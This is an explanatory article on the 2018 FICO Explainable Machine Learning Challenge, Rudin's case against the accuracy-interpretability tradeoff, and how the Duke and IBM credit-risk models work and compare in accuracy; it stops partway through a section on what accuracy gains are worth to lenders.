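# The 2018 FICO Explainable Machine Learning Challenge and Cynthia Rudin's Case Against the Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff

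## Interpretable models, explained black boxes and what the challenge asked for

The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge was a public contest that FICO, the company behind the main consumer credit score in the United States, ran in 2018 with Google and five universities. FICO supplied about 10,000 anonymized applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow as needed against their homes. Teams had to predict which applicants would fall badly behind on their payments and explain the predictions. People mostly remember the contest for the entry from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her team, who submitted a model whose whole calculation a person can read. In 2019 Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin published an essay centered on that entry in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. They argued against the accuracy-interpretability tradeoff,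 the claim that making a model understandable reduces its predictive accuracy.

Rudin heads Duke's Interpretable Machine Learning Lab, which designs predictive models that their users can follow and check. She came to Duke from MIT in 2017, according to Duke Magazine's *Beyond AI's Black Box*, and hospitals use the team's 2HELPS2B risk score. Her interest in interpretability predates the lab. In Quanta Magazine's *Cynthia Rudin Builds AI That Humans Can Understand* (2023), she describes turning a company's accounting records, some from the 1890s, into tiny models that its staff could work with, when nobody taught interpretability.

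### One refusal, with and without a black box

Suppose a lender rejects one applicant from FICO's data, whose record appears in a tutorial for AI Explainability 360, an IBM software toolkit. The applicant has ten credit accounts, half of them with no late payments, and last paid late 16 months ago. Balances on credit cards and similar accounts total 66% of their limits. The applicant's "external risk estimate", a summary score on which higher is better, is 57, compared with an average of 72.

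The lender may have used a black box, a predictive model that is too complicated for a person to follow or whose workings its owner keeps secret. A model made of hundreds of decision trees is opaque even to its builders, while a secret formula might be short enough to fit on an index card. In either case, the applicant can't see how the model calculated their probability of default.

An interpretable model is one that its builders constrain so that people can follow its calculation, for example by allowing only a handful of conditions or only a sum of points. A lender can show an applicant the calculation itself, and the applicant can redo it with different numbers to see what would have changed the answer.

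A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME, a popular method of this kind, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the black box, and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple model to those results and takes the reasons from that model. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) calls the simple model a local surrogate. Our applicant might hear that card balances are too high. That could be useful, but it describes the surrogate, and only for applications similar to this one.

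The Duke team's paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), points out that a surrogate will sometimes give a different answer from the black box, and that even where the answers agree, the surrogate's reasons may not match the black box's calculation. A lender might also refuse one person for having "too many accounts open" while lending to somebody else with just as many. A longer paper on the same model, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), gives an example from credit scores, where a consumer can be praised for low card use and also warned that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky, which leaves it unclear whether to borrow more or less. A short list of reasons from an interpretable model can leave things out too, but anyone who doubts the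 list can check it against the model's calculation.

### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons when they turn an applicant down, in a notice called an adverse-action notice. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes. FICO says in its own research on credit scoring that a lender using an AI model to make decisions needs explanations for them in order to comply.

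The duty covers only the reasons for an individual decision. A lender does not have to publish its model, and credit scores remain proprietary. Lenders therefore need some kind of explanation, and a post-hoc explanation of a black box is one way to provide it.

The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026, but apparently not its requirements for adverse-action notices. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) ranks the final rule, issued April 22 and effective July 21, as the most significant change since the regulation's implementation. The agency's summary, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), covers only three subjects: disparate impact (liability for practices that are neutral on paper but hit a protected group harder), the discouragement of would-be applicants, and special credit programs for particular groups. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB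 Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* focuses on the same subjects, criticizing the rule for weakening enforcement against discrimination, protections against discouragement, and the special programs.

### The contest and its data

FICO announced the challenge on December 7, 2017. Quartz reported the next day that FICO argued machine-learning algorithms without explanations could not meet regulatory requirements, so financial institutions could not adopt them. The partners were Google, Oxford, Imperial College London, MIT, Berkeley and UC Irvine, though an April 2018 release (FICO, 2018) added the Department of Defense and left out Google. Chen and colleagues' claim that this was the first public challenge in explainable machine learning is doubtful, because *Design of an explainable machine learning challenge for video interviews* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues,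 2017) had already described one in computer vision.

The applicants in the data had asked for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000. For each applicant, FICO provided 23 features from credit bureau records and one outcome to predict: whether the person was at least 90 days overdue at any time in the 24 months after the account opened. This is tabular data, in which each column has its own meaning, such as months since the last missed payment, whereas a single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) relies heavily on tabular data in its case against the tradeoff.

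Chen and colleagues note that FICO had already screened the pool for people at risk of default, using a rule it did not disclose, so these were not typical borrowers. The screening may be why the two outcomes are almost equally common. In *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), the cleaned copy on OpenML, the more common outcome accounts for 52% of cases, so a model that made the same prediction for everyone would be right about half the time.

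The file marks missing values with the codes -7, -8 and -9, which Bücker and colleagues describe as no information, no valid information and no bureau data. Some missing values are informative. An applicant who has never paid late has no "months since most recent delinquency", and software that replaces the missing value with zero would make that applicant look newly delinquent. Other rows contain nothing but -9. The full file has 10,459 rows, and the OpenML copy, which omits these rows, has 9,871.

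FICO also set monotonicity constraints, rules that predicted risk may only rise, or only fall, as a given feature increases. The data dictionary, as reproduced by AI Explainability 360, requires risk to fall as 12 of the features increase (such as the age of the oldest account) and to rise with six others (such as the number of credit inquiries in the last six months). The other five have no constraint. Two of the entries look like mistakes because, read literally, they require risk to fall as the number of accounts that were ever 60 or 90 days late increases.

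The constraints could also conflict with the data. When Bücker and colleagues built a traditional scorecard, they found that the default rate did not consistently rise or fall with the time since the last delinquency, so they had to merge two categories by hand to satisfy FICO's constraint.

### How FICO judged the entries

The call for entries, which Data Science Central reposted, said that FICO's data scientists would evaluate the explanations qualitatively. The test that decided first place was more like an experiment. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, who were part of the winning side at IBM Research, report in *AI Explainability 360* (2022) that FICO gave data scientists with domain knowledge explanations of a model as a whole and of single cases, withheld the model's predictions, and had them guess its output. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. FICO did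 not disclose the scores, so nobody outside knows how close the result was.

This test rewards explanations that let an expert reproduce a model's output quickly. That is a sensible goal, and it is hard to pass the test with an explanation that misrepresents the model. But the formula, as IBM reports it, does not measure whether the model's predictions about borrowers are correct. A model that refused everybody would score very well, because a judge could predict its output perfectly and almost instantly. FICO did ask for accurate models and may have screened out poor ones first, though neither its release nor IBM's account mentions such a step. The test also provides little evidence about whether an ordinary applicant could use the explanation, because the judges were specialists.

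The results came out in December 2018 in Montréal, at a workshop on AI in financial services at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. IBM Research won first place and $5,000, and New York University won second place and $2,000. Two undergraduates, Oscar Gomez and Steffen Holter, built the NYU entry over the summer with the computer scientist Enrico Bertini, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. Duke received a separate $3,000 prize, the FICO Recognition Award.

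IBM's winning entry was itself an interpretable model. It consisted of two rules with three conditions each, and an applicant who met either rule counted as a good risk. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *TED*, also from IBM, give the conditions, which are easy to apply to the refused applicant:

| | First rule | Second rule | The applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory accounts | 23 or more | 22 or fewer | 5 |
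| External risk estimate | 70 or more | 76 or more | 57 |
| Card and similar balances, % of limits | 63 or less | 78 or less | 66 |

Everybody has either at least 23 satisfactory accounts or at most 22, so the top row only determines which pair of thresholds applies. This applicant falls under the second rule, passes on balances and fails on the risk estimate. Paying down the cards would have changed the answer only if it also raised the estimate. A judge can work this out in seconds, which is what the scoring favoured. However, the model's most important input, the risk estimate, is itself a score that readers can't inspect, because the dictionary describes it only as a consolidated version of risk markers.

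Finding two such rules takes more computation than the result suggests, because with *d* yes-or-no features there can be as many as 2^*d* − 1 possible rules, far too many to list. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's method in full. The method limits the complexity of the rule set and looks for the set with the lowest error within that limit. It starts from a few candidate rules and repeatedly solves a smaller problem to find another one worth adding. Because the complexity limit is part of the training, no second method has to simplify the model afterwards.

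The New York entry came closer to post-hoc explanation. Gomez and Holter's *Fico-Challenge* describes an interactive display of a model's decisions that shows how each of an applicant's values compares with the rest of the data, highlights the features that mattered most, and, where possible, suggests what would have reversed the decision. The Duke model was the larger of the two interpretable models, combining ten small risk scores into a final one, and its team also built a display for it.

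### Did the rules demand a black box?

Accounts of the task differ. The abstract of Rudin and Radin's essay, available through the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, describes the goal as creating a complicated black box and explaining how it worked, and adds that one team "did not follow the rules". A post from FICO's blog, which insideARM republished, also says that teams had to create and explain a black box. But the post was written after the results and links to the Duke team's account, so it may just be repeating that account.

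The documents from the time of the contest are milder. The call asked for models "with both high accuracy and explainability" and for written explanations of how a trained model functions. It was plainly written with complex models in mind, since it described both them and their predictions as not readily explainable, but it did not require one. FICO described the task in the same terms when it announced the winners. The Duke team's first paper is also more careful than the later essay. In it, Chen and colleagues write that the guidelines asked for explanations of the model, such as which variables mattered, and "did not necessarily ask" for one that is interpretable throughout. They suspected FICO might prefer to keep a secret formula, and were not certain they had served the company's needs as much as its customers'.

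The milder version is probably right. FICO expected black boxes and wrote its call around them, but the call had no rule against simpler models, and FICO gave first prize to a model of six conditions. Duke was also less of a lone dissenter than the abstract suggests, because at least two of the three prize-winning teams had declined to build a black box.

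## How the Duke team's credit-risk model works

The Duke model is a scorecard that Chen and colleagues call a two-layer additive risk model. The first layer divides FICO's 23 features among ten small models, called subscales, each of which gives a probability of default. The second layer multiplies these probabilities by weights, adds them up and converts the total into a final risk. Chen and colleagues based its design on the scores that banks have traditionally built by hand, such as FICO's own, in which payment history counts for 35% and amounts owed for 30%.

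### Turning a feature into points

The team first cut the range of each feature at a few thresholds. It chose them by information gain, which measures how well a cut separates defaulters from everyone else. Information gain is based on entropy, which is 0 for a group with identical outcomes and 1 for an even mix. For each possible threshold, the program splits the applicants in two and averages the entropy of the two groups, weighted by size. It keeps the threshold with the lowest average, then splits the resulting groups in the same way.

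The program cut the External Risk Estimate, an outside summary score on which higher is better, at 64, 71, 76 and 81. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, happen to split the same data at 71. They count 3,566 defaults among the 5,312 people at 70 or below (67%) and 1,169 among the 4,559 people above 70 (26%). This split reduces the entropy from almost exactly 1 to about 0.87.

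Each threshold becomes a yes-or-no condition: the estimate is below 64, below 71, and so on. An applicant who meets a condition gets its points. Written as a formula, the points for a feature *p* with value *x* are

$$f_p(x) = \beta_{p,0} + \sum_{l} \beta_{p,l}\,\mathbb{1}[x < \theta_l], \qquad \beta_{p,l} \ge 0 \text{ for } l \ge 1$$

where each θ is a threshold, each β is a number of points, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

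The ban on negative points guarantees monotonicity. As the estimate rises, an applicant meets fewer conditions and so can only lose points. For features where FICO required risk to rise with the value, the team reversed the conditions ("at or above" instead of "below"). Where FICO set no constraint, the team used ordinary bands and allowed positive or negative points.

An applicant whose estimate is 33 is below all four thresholds and so gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points. Everyone who has an estimate also gets −1.094, which brings this applicant's total to 1.799. The −1.094 can safely be negative because it shifts everyone's total by the same amount.

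The model has a separate condition for each of the three missing-value codes, so it never treats −9 as a very low score. For the External Risk Estimate, −9 (no bureau record) adds 1.094 points, while the other two codes add nothing. A missing value can also be a favorable sign. The model predicts low risk for all 294 people in the data who have an estimate of 81 or more and the code −8 (no usable inquiry on file) for their most recent credit inquiry.

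But the guarantee's value depends on whether the constraints are correct. If the team followed the two entries in FICO's dictionary that look like mistakes, its model couldn't add points for having more accounts that were ever 60 or 90 days late. At best, it could give both features no weight and use other features to account for late payments.

### Ten subscales and one final risk

The team grouped the features by hand, using the data description. The External Risk Estimate has a subscale to itself. "Trade Open Time" combines three features about the age of an applicant's accounts, and "Delinquency" combines four about late payments. Each subscale *k* adds up the points for its features, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability:

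$$r^{[k]}(x) = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{p \in P^{[k]}} f_p(x_p)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 0.5, large positive numbers into values near 1, and large negative numbers into values near 0.

For the applicant with an estimate of 33, the subscale reports a risk of 81.9%. The points alone would give σ(1.799), or 85.8%, so the constant must make up the difference. A risk of 81.9% corresponds to a total of ln(0.819/0.181) = 1.51, which makes the constant 1.51 − 1.80, or about −0.29. (The formula in the 2018 paper has no constant. The 2021 paper includes one, and the published 81.9% only works with it.) With the constant known, the rest of the subscale follows:

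| External Risk Estimate | Points | Risk on this subscale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 1.799 | 82% |
| 64–70 | 1.017 | 67% |
| 71–75 | 0.269 | 50% |
| 76–80 | −0.326 | 35% |
| 81 or more | −1.094 | 20% |
| No bureau record (−9) | 1.094 | 69% |

The refused applicant in the IBM tutorial has an estimate of 57, and so gets the same 82% subscale risk as someone with 33. Because the model groups estimates into ranges to fit in a table, going from 33 to 63 changes nothing, while going from 63 to 64 lowers the subscale's risk by about 14 percentage points.

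The second layer has the same form, with subscale probabilities in place of points:

$$r(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k\, r^{[k]}(x)\Big), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0$$

The weights α can't be negative either, so a lower risk on one subscale can never raise the final risk. The monotonicity guarantee for individual features therefore also holds for the model's output.

The model has the structure of a small neural network with ten hidden units, called subscales. Each feature feeds only one subscale, and the team trained each subscale to predict default by itself. In an ordinary network, every input feeds every hidden unit, and the units' values usually have no clear meaning to a reader.

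The team trained the model using logistic regression with constraints. For each subscale, the program chooses non-negative points that minimize the average logistic loss plus a penalty on the squares of the points. The loss for one person is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a subscale gives an 81.9% probability of default, the loss is 0.20 if the person defaults and 1.71 if the person repays. The penalty keeps the points small to limit fitting to noise in the data. After training all ten subscales, the program trains the second layer on their outputs in the same way. The team could then fine-tune both layers together in very small steps, but Chen and colleagues found in 2018 that training the layers jointly gave almost identical results. The code is public in Chen, Lin and colleagues' repository, *Two-Layer Additive Risk Model*.

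Each subscale is trained separately, so its percentage is the risk of default estimated from only its few features. The 82% above is therefore not the applicant's overall risk. The subscales also overlap, since someone with many late payments probably has a low External Risk Estimate too, and the second layer's weights have to account for that.

### How "Demo 1" reaches 95.2%

The team's online display includes a sample applicant, "Demo 1", whose final risk is 95.2%. The display ranks the subscales by contribution, which is each subscale's probability multiplied by its weight. Delinquency contributes 1.973 and Trade Open Time contributes 1.947.

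These two subscales add up to 3.92, more than the total of 2.99 that corresponds to a risk of 95.2%. The other eight subscales and the constant *b* must therefore add up to about −0.93. No subscale can contribute less than zero, so the constant must be about −0.93 or lower.

To produce reasons, the display takes the top two subscales and, within each, the two conditions that gave the applicant the most points. For Demo 1 it reports:

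1. The code for the worst delinquency in the last 12 months is 6 or less (lower codes are worse).
2. At most 95% of accounts have never been late.
3. The average age of the accounts is 48 months or less.
4. The average age of the accounts is 69 months or less.

The fourth reason adds nothing, because anyone whose accounts average 48 months or less also meets the 69-month condition. Demo 1 therefore gets only three distinct reasons. The repetition occurs because each one-sided condition counts as a separate factor.

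The ranking also measures every contribution from zero, which is a less visible weakness. Suppose an applicant's risk is only 40% on a subscale with a weight of 4, and 95% on one with a weight of 1.5. The first subscale contributes 1.6 and the second about 1.4, so the display would rank the first higher, although the second looks much more like the reason for a refusal.

Lenders can instead select the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with other people. According to Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the official interpretations of Regulation B describe comparisons with applicants at or just above the passing score, and with all applicants. In their simulation of credit-bureau data, which used a different kind of model from the Duke team's, the leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants when Sudjianto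 and Burakov compared them with similar people who had narrowly passed instead of a random sample of those who had passed. Opening up a model therefore does not settle which of its many numbers count as the reasons, but it does allow someone who disagrees with the lender's ranking to calculate another.

### Short rules that hold for every past case

The display also shows a summary-explanation, a short rule that covers the applicant and holds for every past case in the data that meets its conditions. For a person listed as Observation 6, the conditions are an External Risk Estimate of 63 or less and balances on credit cards and similar accounts of at least 73% of their limits. The model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people in the data who meet both conditions (7.1% of the total).

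The team finds these rules by solving a minimum set cover problem, which asks for the smallest collection of sets that together include every item on a list. The list here is everybody for whom the model predicts the opposite outcome. Each condition that is true of the applicant excludes some of these people, namely those who don't meet it. For Observation 6, the first condition excludes everyone predicted to be low-risk with an estimate of 64 or more. Some low-risk people may still remain, and the second condition has to exclude all of them. In symbols, with *z* equal to 1 for each condition *p* in the rule and 0 otherwise, the program solves

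$$\min \sum_{p} z_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{p\,:\,i \text{ fails } p} z_p \ge 1 \text{ for every person } i \text{ with the opposite prediction}$$

where *p* ranges only over conditions that the applicant meets. Set cover is hard in general, but with this dataset each rule took under seven seconds.

The shortest rule may cover very few people, and a rule that describes only three applicants is not much of a pattern. The team therefore also searched for the rule that covers the most people, first at the shortest possible length and then with one or two extra conditions allowed. It did this for every applicant in the data:

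| Search | Average number of conditions | Share of rules covering fewer than 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest rule | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Widest coverage at the same length | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| One extra condition allowed | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Two extra conditions allowed | 4.4 | 0.2% |

The second row has half as many very narrow rules as the first, and its rules are no longer. In later rows, wider coverage requires longer rules. The display shows the shortest rule it can find that covers more than 10 people and, if there is none, searches again with a minimum of 5. If that also fails, an error message marks the applicant as an outlier, which is a useful warning to treat the prediction with more care.

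These rules summarize the model's predictions, but the model does not use them to make its decisions. Several rules can apply to one applicant. The refused applicant from the IBM tutorial has card balances of 66%, so the rule for Observation 6 does not apply. But the applicant meets another of the team's rules, which covers 812 people and requires an External Risk Estimate of 71 or less, a credit inquiry within about the last month, and at most 84% of accounts never late. The Duke model therefore also predicts default for this applicant. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) quotes another rule that fits the applicant, from earlier work on the same data. It covers 594 people and requires an estimate of 63 or less and an average account age of 48 months or less. A lender could truthfully send the applicant either rule, but each would suggest different reasons for the refusal.

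The rules, which the team calls "globally consistent", are guaranteed to hold only for people in the dataset. *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2023) limits the guarantee to predictions "on past data". A new applicant with an estimate of 60 and balances of 75% could have an otherwise spotless record and get a low risk prediction. If the 700 people were a random test of a rule chosen in advance, the true share of exceptions would probably be under half a percent. For a rule that covers 11 people, it could be as high as a quarter. The real figures are somewhat worse because the program selects rules that have no exceptions in the data.

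With this model, a lender could test the rule more thoroughly by giving every feature the rule leaves out its lowest-risk value and recalculating. If the model still predicts default, the rule holds for every possible applicant. This check is easy because each feature adds its points separately within one subscale, and it would be much harder with a black box.

Finally, the display lists five similar past cases. It ranks the people who meet the same summary-explanation by how many yes-or-no conditions they share with the applicant, so External Risk Estimates of 73 and 75 count as identical. In the published example, the applicant has an estimate of 61 and accounts that average 29 months old. The model predicted default for all five people listed, and four of them did default.

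The predictions always agree because everybody who meets the rule gets the same one. Only the column of actual outcomes can give evidence against the model. In this example, the one neighbour who repaid is slight evidence against it.

### How far "fully interpretable" goes

In 2018 Chen and colleagues said they aimed for a model that was "fully and globally interpretable". Their model meets that description if it means that a person can inspect every step. Anyone using the display can type in 23 values, click on a subscale and see each condition, its points and the resulting probability.

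The model's output is hard to predict in one's head. The External Risk Estimate alone has eight numbers attached to it, counting the missing-value codes. If the other features have about as many, the whole model has around 200 numbers, plus eleven sigmoids.

The sigmoids also make the points harder to interpret, because the same number of points can affect two applicants differently. An extra 0.782 points raises a subscale's risk from 50% to 69% if the total was 0, but only from 95% to 98% if the total was already 3. A reader therefore needs to know the rest of an applicant's delinquency record to tell how much one more late payment would change the subscale's risk.

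Chen and colleagues concede that additive models "are not easy to compute by hand", but argue that ease of calculation is the wrong test. They say a loan officer needs a graded risk that takes the whole credit history into account, and that people distrust models that ignore most of it. That seems reasonable for a loan officer with a computer, but less convincing for an applicant with a letter, who would probably do better with a scorecard like the one in *FasterRisk* (2022) for the same data. In that scorecard, an External Risk Estimate of 78 or less adds 2 points, and one of 70 or less adds another 2. The applicant adds up a few whole numbers like these and looks up the total in a table, where −4 means a risk of 8% and 10 means 92%.

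The more serious problem is the External Risk Estimate, which outsiders can't inspect. FICO's data dictionary, as reproduced in AI Explainability 360, doesn't list the risk markers behind the score or give a formula. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) attributes the score to a third-party service. Babbar and colleagues, who include Rudin, call it "a black-box metric computed by external agencies". They also describe people who score 70 or below as low-risk, although by their own count two-thirds of that group defaulted. If specialists can read the score backwards, an ordinary applicant is unlikely to work out what it means.

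This input alone moves the risk on its subscale from 20% to 82%, and it appears in three of the four summary-explanations that the 2021 paper prints. The Duke team's model is fully interpretable only as a calculation from 23 given numbers, one of which is the output of a black box. The team did not introduce this problem, since FICO supplied the field to every team and IBM's winning rules also depend on it.

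That limits what an applicant can learn from the display. Somebody can lower the card balances on the screen, leave the External Risk Estimate at 57 and see the predicted risk fall, but actually paying down the cards might also change the estimate by an unknown amount. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid a similar problem by always changing balances, limits and their ratio together, because changing one alone would create a record that no applicant could have. Nobody can do the same for the External Risk Estimate without its formula.

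The monotonicity guarantee has the same gap. It ensures that an older account will not raise the predicted risk only if everything else stays the same, including the External Risk Estimate. If the hidden formula behind that estimate produced a worse score after some improvement in a person's record, the final predicted risk could still go up.

A lender could close the gap by publishing the formula for the estimate or by leaving the estimate out. Sudjianto and Burakov left it out of their analysis of the FICO data, which groups 21 other fields by subject. Removing it from the Duke model would mean deleting one subscale and retraining the second layer, which would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

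## Was the interpretable model as accurate as the black boxes?

On FICO's data, the Duke team's interpretable model was as accurate as the black boxes, or too close to distinguish in the published tests. It scored about 0.6 percentage points higher than the best black box in the team's own comparison, and about 0.6 points lower than a neural network in a later one. The evidence on whether interpretable models usually do this well on other data is more mixed.

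### What the tradeoff claim says

Suppose a lender can pick any model from a large class *F*, and a smaller class *G* contains only the models in *F* that a person can follow. Every model in *G* is also in *F*, so requiring an interpretable model can only worsen the best possible fit to the training data on past applicants or leave it unchanged.

Lenders care about new applicants, though. Let *R* be a model's error rate on them, let *f*\* and *g*\* be the best models in the two classes, and let *f̂* and *ĝ* be the models that training actually produces from limited data. Then

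$$R(\hat g)-R(\hat f)=\underbrace{R(g^*)-R(f^*)}_{\text{cost of the constraint}}-\underbrace{\Big[\big(R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\big)-\big(R(\hat g)-R(g^*)\big)\Big]}_{\text{saving from less overfitting}}$$

Requiring interpretability can't raise the best accuracy available in *F*, and it leaves that accuracy unchanged if the best model in *F* is already interpretable. The requirement tends to reduce overfitting when data are scarce or noisy, because a flexible model also learns chance patterns in its training data. An interpretable model is less accurate on new applicants only when the accuracy lost to the requirement exceeds the accuracy gained from less overfitting.

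Denying the tradeoff could mean that the Duke team lost no accuracy on FICO's data, that interpretable models lose none on most tabular data, or that they lose none anywhere. Rudin defends the second claim but not the third. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a tradeoff, and writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on properly prepared structured data with meaningful features. She allows that some high-stakes application might need a black box, but says she has never encountered such an application.

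Rudin's main example is a chart that DARPA, the US military's research agency, printed in a call for proposals on explainable AI. It shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart wasn't produced from data and that its axes have no units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018. Finally, she objects to assuming a fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any version of the data. Interpreting the results, then finding and correcting mistakes in the data, led to larger gains.

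These are good reasons to ignore the chart. They don't tell us what a chart with real data would look like.

### The Duke team's comparison

Chen and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts with the same mix of outcomes, trained each model on nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test set. They tested most models twice, once on FICO's original columns and once on the yes-or-no threshold conditions the Duke model uses ("steps" in the table). XGBoost, the strongest of the tree-based black boxes, adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

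| Model | Features | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke two-layer model | Steps | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Single-layer version | Steps | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost | Steps | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost | Original | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Best neural network | Steps | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | Steps | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Logistic regression | Original | 69.9% | 0.771 |
| IBM's rules | – | 71.1% | 0.621 |

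AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Preparing the features mattered more than choosing the model. Converting the features to steps raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points and logistic regression's by 3.2, while replacing XGBoost with the Duke model added only 0.6. The gain for logistic regression makes sense because it can only fit a straight line to an original column, while steps let the predicted risk jump where the risk in the data does.

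The second layer adds almost no accuracy. The single-layer version, which puts all the steps into one sum without subscales, comes within 0.2 points of the full model. The argument for the ten subscales therefore has to be that they make the model easier to read.

The team used paired t-tests, which compare the size of a lead with how much it varies across the ten parts. It reports that the Duke model was significantly better than single decision trees, random forests, ordinary boosted trees and some of the neural networks, but doesn't list XGBoost or logistic regression on steps. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two models are equally accurate, and because the ten training sets overlap heavily, such tests are somewhat too likely to find significant differences. But the averages slightly favor the Duke model, so these results don't suggest that the black boxes were more accurate.

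### Were the black boxes well tuned?

Modern black boxes have many settings, and a careless choice can lower accuracy by several points. The Duke paper doesn't describe a search for good settings. The comparison may also favor the Duke model because the team designed it for this dataset, down to the grouping of the features, but seems to have used the black boxes off the shelf.

Results from other groups suggest that some of the Duke team's comparison models were weak. The team's random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.744 on the original columns and 0.757 on steps. In *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) got 0.791 on the HELOC data from a random forest with default settings. Their XGBoost scored 0.794 with default settings and 0.797 after tuning, while the Duke team's scored 0.782 on the original columns.

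These comparisons are rough, since Erickson and colleagues warn that benchmarks often use different versions of a dataset under the same name. Still, a gap of nearly five points for the same method is hard to explain that way. The Duke team's strongest competitor, XGBoost on steps, looks about right at 0.800, so the finding of equal accuracy still holds. But the benefit of steps for boosted trees is probably smaller than the Duke team's results suggest, because boosted trees set their own thresholds and seem to perform well without steps.

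### An AUC that can't be right

IBM's score of 0.621 is odd. Its model gives only a yes or a no, and for such a model the AUC has a simple form. Pick a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter. The rule ranks them correctly if it flags only the defaulter, and a tie counts as half. The AUC then works out to

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac{1}{2}(s+t)$$

where *s* is the share of defaulters the rule flags and *t* is the share of non-defaulters it passes. Accuracy is a similar average with weights equal to the sizes of the two groups, which are about 0.52 and 0.48 here. The difference between accuracy and AUC is therefore 0.02 × (*s* − *t*), or at most about two points. The Duke team's table has a difference of nine.

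Results from a later paper on the same data confirm the arithmetic. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues tested a one-condition rule that flags 72.4% of defaulters and passes 68.9% of non-defaulters. Those two rates average 70.7%, and they report an AUC of 70.6% and an accuracy of 70.7%.

If the reported accuracy of IBM's rules is correct, their AUC should be between 0.69 and 0.73. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they calculated 0.621. They may have derived a graded score from the rules, or made a mistake. They cite the figure as evidence that yes-or-no rules rank applicants poorly. That is true to a lesser degree, since a model that sorts everybody into two groups can't rank people within a group, and an AUC of 0.71 is still well below 0.806.

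### A neural network that did slightly better

Davis and colleagues, a team from MIT, FICO and Peking University, reran the Duke model alongside their own models in 2023. They used five folds instead of ten, so their figures are comparable with each other but not directly with the Duke team's:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, recoded features | 74.75% | 0.814 |
| Duke two-layer model | 74.12% | 0.810 |
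| Neural network, yes-or-no features | 74.10% | 0.806 |
| Random forest, 140 trees | 73.77% | 0.798 |
| Shallow decision tree | 72.28% | 0.742 |
| One-condition rule | 70.71% | 0.706 |

They conclude that the neural network outperforms the Duke model, but the evidence is thin. The lead is 0.63 points, each figure has a standard error of nearly a point, and they report no test of the difference. Their other network did no better than the Duke model. They attribute the gap between their two networks to the inputs, although the networks also differ in size and training. The better network replaces each value with the logarithm of the ratio between the shares of good and bad borrowers who fall in its range. Feature preparation seems to matter here too.

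The winning network is also tiny. With 23 inputs and three hidden layers of five units each, it has 186 weights, about as many numbers as the Duke model contains. It is harder to follow only because its units mix all the features together.

The rule in the last row of the table predicts default for anyone whose External Risk Estimate is below 72 and uses none of the other 22 features. The other models gain about four points by using them. Rules and shallow trees get only part of that gain, so there is a tradeoff on this dataset if "interpretable" means simple enough to memorize. With a scorecard the size of the Duke model, the loss is too small to measure.

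The borrowers in the file opened their credit lines between March 2000 and March 2002, and both teams tested on random held-out portions of that group. Neither comparison shows which model would have been more accurate for borrowers a few years later, when the housing market had changed.

### What a point is worth to a lender

Each additional percentage point of accuracy means ten more correct decisions per 1,000 applicants. Davis and colleagues argue that even small gains matter in a market this large. That is plausible, and although they don't quantify the benefit, their error rates allow a rough estimate.

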